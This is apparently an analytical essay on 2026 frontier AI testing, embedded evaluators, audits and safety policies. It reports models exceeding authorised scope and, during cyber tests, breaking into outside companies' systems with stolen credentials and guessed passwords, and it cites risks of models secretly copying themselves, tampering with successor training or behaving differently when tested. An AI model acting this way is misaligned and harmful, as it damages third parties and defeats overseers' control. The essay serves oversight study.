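The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI halted its release on 28 September because the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

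That decision concerned behaviour rather than capability, since GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed because of what it tended to do without permission. In 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had called for alignment evaluations, which test for such behaviour, but most of the promises companies made that year were about capabilities. OpenAI is not known to have published a threshold that the model failed to meet. The decision therefore shows that its researchers could stop a launch, but it doesn't show that a rule would have stopped this one without their intervention.

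Shelving a new flagship is costly, especially for a company whose rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched only that month. The decision also made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into another company's systems. The test still mattered, because without it OpenAI might have learned about the problem from its customers.

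All three decisions differ from the launches of 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though the American and British institutes had got past its safeguards. But in each case, the developer decided how serious the finding was. The public knows which models a company held back, but not how many others it released despite worrying results.

### When models under test reached real systems

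Cyber evaluations normally run on isolated networks. If the isolation fails, the model may attack a real system. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into other organisations' systems during testing.

The incidents became public between July and September, according to KTVU. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up, after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials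 in a public repository in the other two.

Google reported its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The other disclosures suggest that one company's admission made it harder for the rest to stay silent, much as an overdue system card had prompted questions in 2025. None of these incidents would have appeared in a typical table of test scores, which records whether the model solved the task and not what else it did.

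Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations in July and later resumed them. It probably paused them because the tests themselves had become a source of harm. An outside firm may run such an evaluation on its own computers, so securing the developer's network is not enough to make it safe. Where testing is the norm, stopping usually looks like a lapse, but in this case it would have been more reckless to continue without checking that the tests were isolated.

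The models that most need a cyber evaluation are also the most dangerous to evaluate, so more testing is not always safer. A model that can find unknown flaws can do real damage if it escapes from a practice network, whereas a weak model may do nothing of note.

### Risks that arise before release

A test shortly before launch could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in the model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this example to argue against relying on the final checkpoint, the version of a model that is about to go on sale. Apollo describes three limitations of such tests:

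- Some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment. For instance, a model could start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when they see something suspicious.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested, and its behaviour then says less about how it acts at other times.

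Apollo is paid to do embedded evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the point about timing still holds. Release is a poor deadline for testing a model that works as an agent on the developer's own systems for weeks or months beforehand. That deadline made sense when the main fear was that a member of the public would misuse a chatbot, since nobody outside the developer could do so before launch.

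Before the summer's incidents, METR had tried tying a risk assessment to a set period, 16 February to 16 March, instead of waiting for a particular launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to the most capable models they were using internally, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes.

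### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions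 without revealing the withheld material.

These terms are much better for the evaluator than those of an ordinary test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reached the model through an interface, worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first also sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic still requires approval for publication at the lowest of its three access levels, which is the level it gave SecureBio.

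A separate project at Anthropic shows how much a company can still conceal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and using data on training and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

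METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). His argument is a serious one, but the redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

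METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only a prompt interface and a week could hardly have reached that conclusion, because it concerns how much the company's own researchers gain from the models.

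OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and announced them on 16 November:

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; second assessment only preliminarily agreed |
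| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The details come from the assessors and from OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

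Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

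These restrictions matter because an employee may mention a problem the assessor did not know to look for. But Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which a conventional test report might not mention.

By early December, embedded evaluators were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its agreements. Neither Apollo nor Transluce could have finished by then, since even Transluce's six weeks, counted from its announcement on 13 November, ran until Christmas. No embedded evaluator was yet known to have changed a decision.

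### The White House Accord and the idea of an audit

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies agreed to internal controls and to outside checks on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the Accord. The signatories had until the end of December to hire their external auditors.

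In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* defined an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit covers the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions, whereas a short model test measures one version of one model.

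If a company claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents, a tester with a week and a prompt interface can find out whether the model will try something forbidden, but not whether anyone would notice. An auditor could compare the monitoring records with the records of computer use, look for agents that the monitors missed, and ask engineers what happened after the last alarm. The paper calls for audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold, for example if the company changes its monitoring.

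The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper regards this as the best of current practice. The next level requires more non-public information and a view of risks across the company. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

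METR's position at Anthropic has some features of the second level, including access to internal systems, but it is a private arrangement in which the company chose its evaluator. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that standard terms be used to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also acknowledges that audits could become a box-ticking exercise without good standards. Illinois's compliance audits may have the same weakness.

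No evaluator working under the 2026 arrangements is known to have the power to stop a training run or a launch, however thorough its audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic no longer had a firm promise to pause, having dropped it in February.

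Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay is therefore evidence of caution, but not evidence that a test result changed a decision. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, which adds a check before one kind of internal deployment rather than before public release.

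Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wrote of "costly delays". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show what the delay will cost in lost sales, but the rise weakens the assumption that investors always punish caution. Anthropic may also have wanted to answer its critics. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

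In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. According to Grande (2026), OpenAI's leaders also called for tighter rules that day, and both companies cited their own recent pauses in support. Such a law would bind competitors that had not paused.

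## Whether the promises caused the change, and whether weak tests count as progress

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. A company can evidently be cautious without a promise, so the promises of 2023 and 2024 may have changed little. Whether the testing did any good is a separate question, because the tests could have been useful or useless whether or not promises led to them.

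### Five possible causes

Companies may have tested for reasons other than their promises: governments asked them to, they expected a law to require it, customers wanted it, or new models alarmed them. Each of these causes would have left different evidence.

| Possible cause | When testing should have grown | Who should have tested most |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | After July 2023 and May 2024, and around deadlines | Signatories, more than equally capable non-signatories |
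| Government requests | Once a government had testers and asked for access | Companies a government could put pressure on, whether or not they had signed |
| Expected law | As a law became likely, with a decline if its prospects fell | Companies the law would cover, whether or not they had signed |
| Customer demand | As cautious businesses began to buy | Companies that sell mainly to businesses |
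| Alarm at capabilities | When a model proved unexpectedly capable | Developers of the most capable models, whether or not they had signed |

Alarm about new models best explains how the practice began. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and recruited outsiders to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, eleven months before the White House commitments. Alarm explains less of what came later. In 2024, the American and British institutes tested two models that mostly performed about as well as those already on the market. The Future of Life Institute found no outside testing of DeepSeek's R1, although R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

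The best evidence that the promises caused the change is the spread of frontier safety policies after Seoul. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, apparently covered three, since one sentence in the December 2025 edition still refers to "all three policies". By December 2025 there were twelve, at least eleven of them from signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, are not on METR's list, but neither are six of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu.ai, so signing did not always lead to a policy.

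Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's appeared three months after Anthropic's, which fits this claim. However, Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR developed and pitched the idea of such policies in 2023, when METR (then ARC Evals) was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies may have been responding to the same advocates.

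Karnofsky also gives the most detailed account of a promise changing what a company did. He believes that without something like its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into its products, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that sold its models to run the same filters. This work involved departments with different managers and priorities, and a published goal made it harder for any of them to put it off. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the revision of the policy, so he is not neutral, but he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

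Government requests explain access to unreleased models better than the companies' promises do. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers go first, which put British testers' access in doubt for nearly three weeks, although the companies' promises had not changed. But government requests can't explain why OpenAI brought in ARC, because neither the US nor the British government had a testing institute then.

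Regulation became less likely in Britain and the United States in early 2025, just as system cards began to arrive late or not at all. One would expect this if companies had been testing to please lawmakers. But the companies say they kept testing, and most of the missing cards were eventually published.

Meta made its main promises, the White House and Seoul commitments, before it published a thin model card for Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it published a long report on Muse Spark. The promises alone cannot explain this improvement, because they were already in place when Meta published the Llama 4 card. Between the two publications, California's law took effect and Meta built a model that, without safeguards, reached the company's high-risk threshold. Either could explain the improvement.

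Customer demand is the explanation with the least support. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to hundreds of millions of people for more than two weeks before Google published a model card. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, stands out for its openness but not for red-teaming. Its customers may value documentation without caring much about tests for weapons-related capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that doubts about AI's trustworthiness can discourage its use, and that investors and insurers need ways to check companies' claims. Demand for testing may therefore grow, but this is little evidence that demand drove testing before 2026.

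### xAI's late agreement

xAI took part in the Bletchley session on testing in November 2023 and signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but signed a testing agreement with the US government only in May 2026. It did not break a promise by waiting, because neither text required it to give governments access. Still, if those promises had been pushing xAI towards government testing, two years is a long time for them to take effect.

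Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments, reached their agreements at the same time as xAI, which had not. This makes a common outside cause more likely, such as a request from CAISI or alarm about AI's hacking abilities. The wording of the official announcement suggests a request. But without knowing when CAISI first approached each company, we cannot tell whether the company replied slowly or CAISI asked late.

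The agreement did not make xAI consistent about publishing either, since Grok 4.5 came out two months later without a system card.

### Who chose to sign

Early signatories of the White House commitments scored much higher in Wang and colleagues' study than later ones. This doesn't show that signing improved anyone's conduct, because the study included no companies that had declined to sign.

Suppose five of ten companies already test their models. Those five sign a promise to test because it requires nothing new of them, and the other five decline. A survey would then find that every signatory tests and no other company does, even though the promise didn't change any company's behavior.

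Comparing what the same company did before and after signing is more informative. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before it promised anything, so its later testing is weak evidence that promises work. Naver, Cohere and G42 are better evidence because they apparently had no policy when they signed at Seoul, and each later published one. Alarm is a poor explanation for those policies, since none of the three companies was building the most capable models.

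However, some of these policies are thin. METR found no capability thresholds in those of Naver, Cohere or Nvidia. Cohere's policy focuses on harms such as malware, discrimination and insecure code rather than catastrophes. The promises therefore had their clearest effect on companies whose models posed less danger, and mainly led those companies to produce documents.

### The argument for starting with weak tests

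People who defended the early policies knew that the tests were weak. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). "RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy, an early name for a frontier safety policy. Some people were then calling for a general pause in AI development. Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and that companies could write such conditions into their policies. He expected companies to agree more readily early on, because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models.

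Karnofsky called such rules "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if necessary. Defenders argue in four steps that such rules lead to something better.

1. **Testing becomes routine.** A company that tests every model has to hire staff, build tools and leave time before a launch, however crude its first tests are. It can then improve them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who re-run a developer's tests often find mistakes in the original set-up, or discover that a small change in a prompt alters the score. Nobody can correct a test that nobody runs.

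2. **Omissions become visible.** Critics could ask where Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was because Google's competitors usually published one. Karnofsky describes a similar effect inside Anthropic after it published a report on its safeguards in 2025. When colleagues considered changing a filter, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

3. **Standards rise.** Companies can compete on the quality of their reports. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, according to GovAI. Evaluators learn too. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a METR employee says the organisation tries to keep answering how dangerous current systems are, partly so that it can inform the response if politicians become more willing to act.

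4. **Lawmakers adopt what companies already do.** Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which most companies follow a standard and a few do not. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if there was enough political will, and thought they might be the best available if there was not.

The fourth step has partly happened, since California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require large developers to have a framework. Karnofsky himself observed in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause, and lawmakers had found it easier to require what companies already did.

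Starting with weak tests could make it harder to require stronger ones later. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes early norms as "soft law" that shapes what regulators can realistically demand later. If companies get used to one-week tests, a lawmaker who asks for four weeks may seem unreasonable.

### Reports that reassure too much

Zach Stein-Perlman objected in 2025 that companies' reports can reassure readers without supporting the companies' claims. The conclusion that a model is safe may not follow from the test results, even if the report lists twenty tests and looks scientific. For example, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet dangerous, but left out of its chart the human experts' scores that Reed and colleagues later added.

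A commenter on Hubinger's post similarly argued in 2023 that a policy that only looks adequate to governments would be much worse than an obviously inadequate one, because governments would see no reason to act. Hubinger replied that he shared this worry, and that good policies would take advocacy and policy work.

Defenders can also reply that publication lets other people find the mistakes. Reed and colleagues could question Google's chart because Google had published it, and METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold. This reply is convincing for experts, who can check a report and make their criticism heard, but less so for a lawmaker who reads only the conclusion.

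Hubinger was also too confident about the tests. In 2023 he thought that testers who fine-tuned a model and did careful engineering could measure its capabilities reliably. Critics answered that users might later draw out capabilities that its testers had missed. In 2026 Anthropic, his employer, wrote that the science of evaluation could not settle whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds the company had set.

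Karnofsky, although a defender, gives another reason to distrust reassuring reports. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

His remedy is for the company to describe the risk without attaching such a heavy automatic penalty. This lets the company report bad news more honestly, but also makes the news easier to ignore. Another remedy is to let someone else judge the result, and the embedded evaluators of 2026 are a step towards that.

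### Displacing ordinary risk management

Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies skip the first step of risk management. In other dangerous industries, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces those that are too high, and monitors the results.

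American regulators expect a nuclear reactor design to keep core damage to about once in 10,000 years of operation, and the best existing plants are estimated at about once in a million years. A frontier safety policy lists the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but it doesn't set a limit on how likely a disaster may be before the company must stop. Campos treats capability tests as part of monitoring. They can show whether a known danger is growing, but they can't replace a search for unknown ones, such as two abilities that are dangerous only in combination.

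Campos feared that the name "responsible scaling" would persuade policymakers that companies had the risk under control. He wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments", admit that they could not show these were sufficient, and say what regulation would be sufficient.

Supporters of voluntary policies denied that they wanted them to replace regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who had helped refine the idea, says that voluntary policies are no substitute for it. Karnofsky adds that nobody yet understands AI risks well enough to write detailed rules for managing them. Campos had anticipated this argument, noting that nuclear engineers began to estimate the chance of rare accidents in the 1970s, when such accidents were still poorly understood. He thinks the practice made the industry more careful.

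Events have partly supported each side. Four laws on frontier models have passed, so voluntary policies did not prevent regulation. But those laws mostly kept the structure Campos had criticised. The European Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, requires companies to define measurable risk levels by what a model can do, and makes estimates of the risk itself optional. California lets each company describe its own thresholds. No one can know whether lawmakers would have written stricter rules, or none at all, without the companies' policies to copy.

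Campos's advice about labelling fared better. Since 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky now agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

The policies may also have drawn people and money away from other work. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* guessed that about 60 per cent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans that combined evaluations with company commitments. Another thought the estimate was too high, but neither offered a count.

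### Rules that companies can rewrite

The most damaging objection is that a company can change its promise when keeping it becomes a burden. According to GovAI, Anthropic gradually weakened its promise to pause. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and in 2026 it dropped the promise to pause.

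Critics say Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. One reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not revise the policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. But a year's delay protects the public only if a dangerous model takes longer than that to arrive. Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong action, because nobody can predict what will matter in a few years.

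Karnofsky has changed his mind about some of this, but less than his critics suggest. He says he never expected companies to pause voluntarily for long. His critics quote his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, which says that companies will delay a model "if needed", but he points out that it also allows for escape clauses. Since the paper contains both passages, readers could reasonably have thought the commitment was firmer than he meant. He admits one clear mistake. He and METR had imagined that models would cross a recognisable line, early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. In practice, the test results were too ambiguous to reveal such a line.

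Hubinger's view seems to have shifted further. In a comment from the 2026 discussion that is evidently his, he says people should now "downweight the theory of change" behind the policies, because it depended on regulation that had become extremely unlikely. He presumably meant rules that could halt the development of a dangerous model, since laws requiring frameworks already existed. GovAI's reviewers first reacted badly to the revision, then decided an honest statement was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still feared other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

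### What has happened since 2023

METR's history is the best evidence that testing grew stronger gradually. It began with limited access to early versions of GPT-4, and three years later it had staff working inside Anthropic. The early test was too weak to settle much about GPT-4, but it helped create an organisation that could do more later. The repairs companies made after government testing in 2025 also support the view that weak tests count as progress.

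The critics can point out that Anthropic's disclosed testing windows did not get longer and that its thresholds did not produce the agreement about danger that the company had hoped for. The firmest promise of 2023 also disappeared before the more demanding safety levels took effect, much as the critics had predicted.

Other events fit both accounts. In 2025, people noticed when system cards were missing at release, but companies could keep selling the models while the public waited for the cards. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 may reflect habits that years of testing helped form, or it may have had little to do with tests.

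Illinois's audits should provide clearer evidence from January 2028. The defenders will have a much stronger case if companies keep adding demanding tests even though an auditor could catch them breaking their own rules, and the critics will have a much stronger case if companies cut their frameworks down to what they can easily pass.
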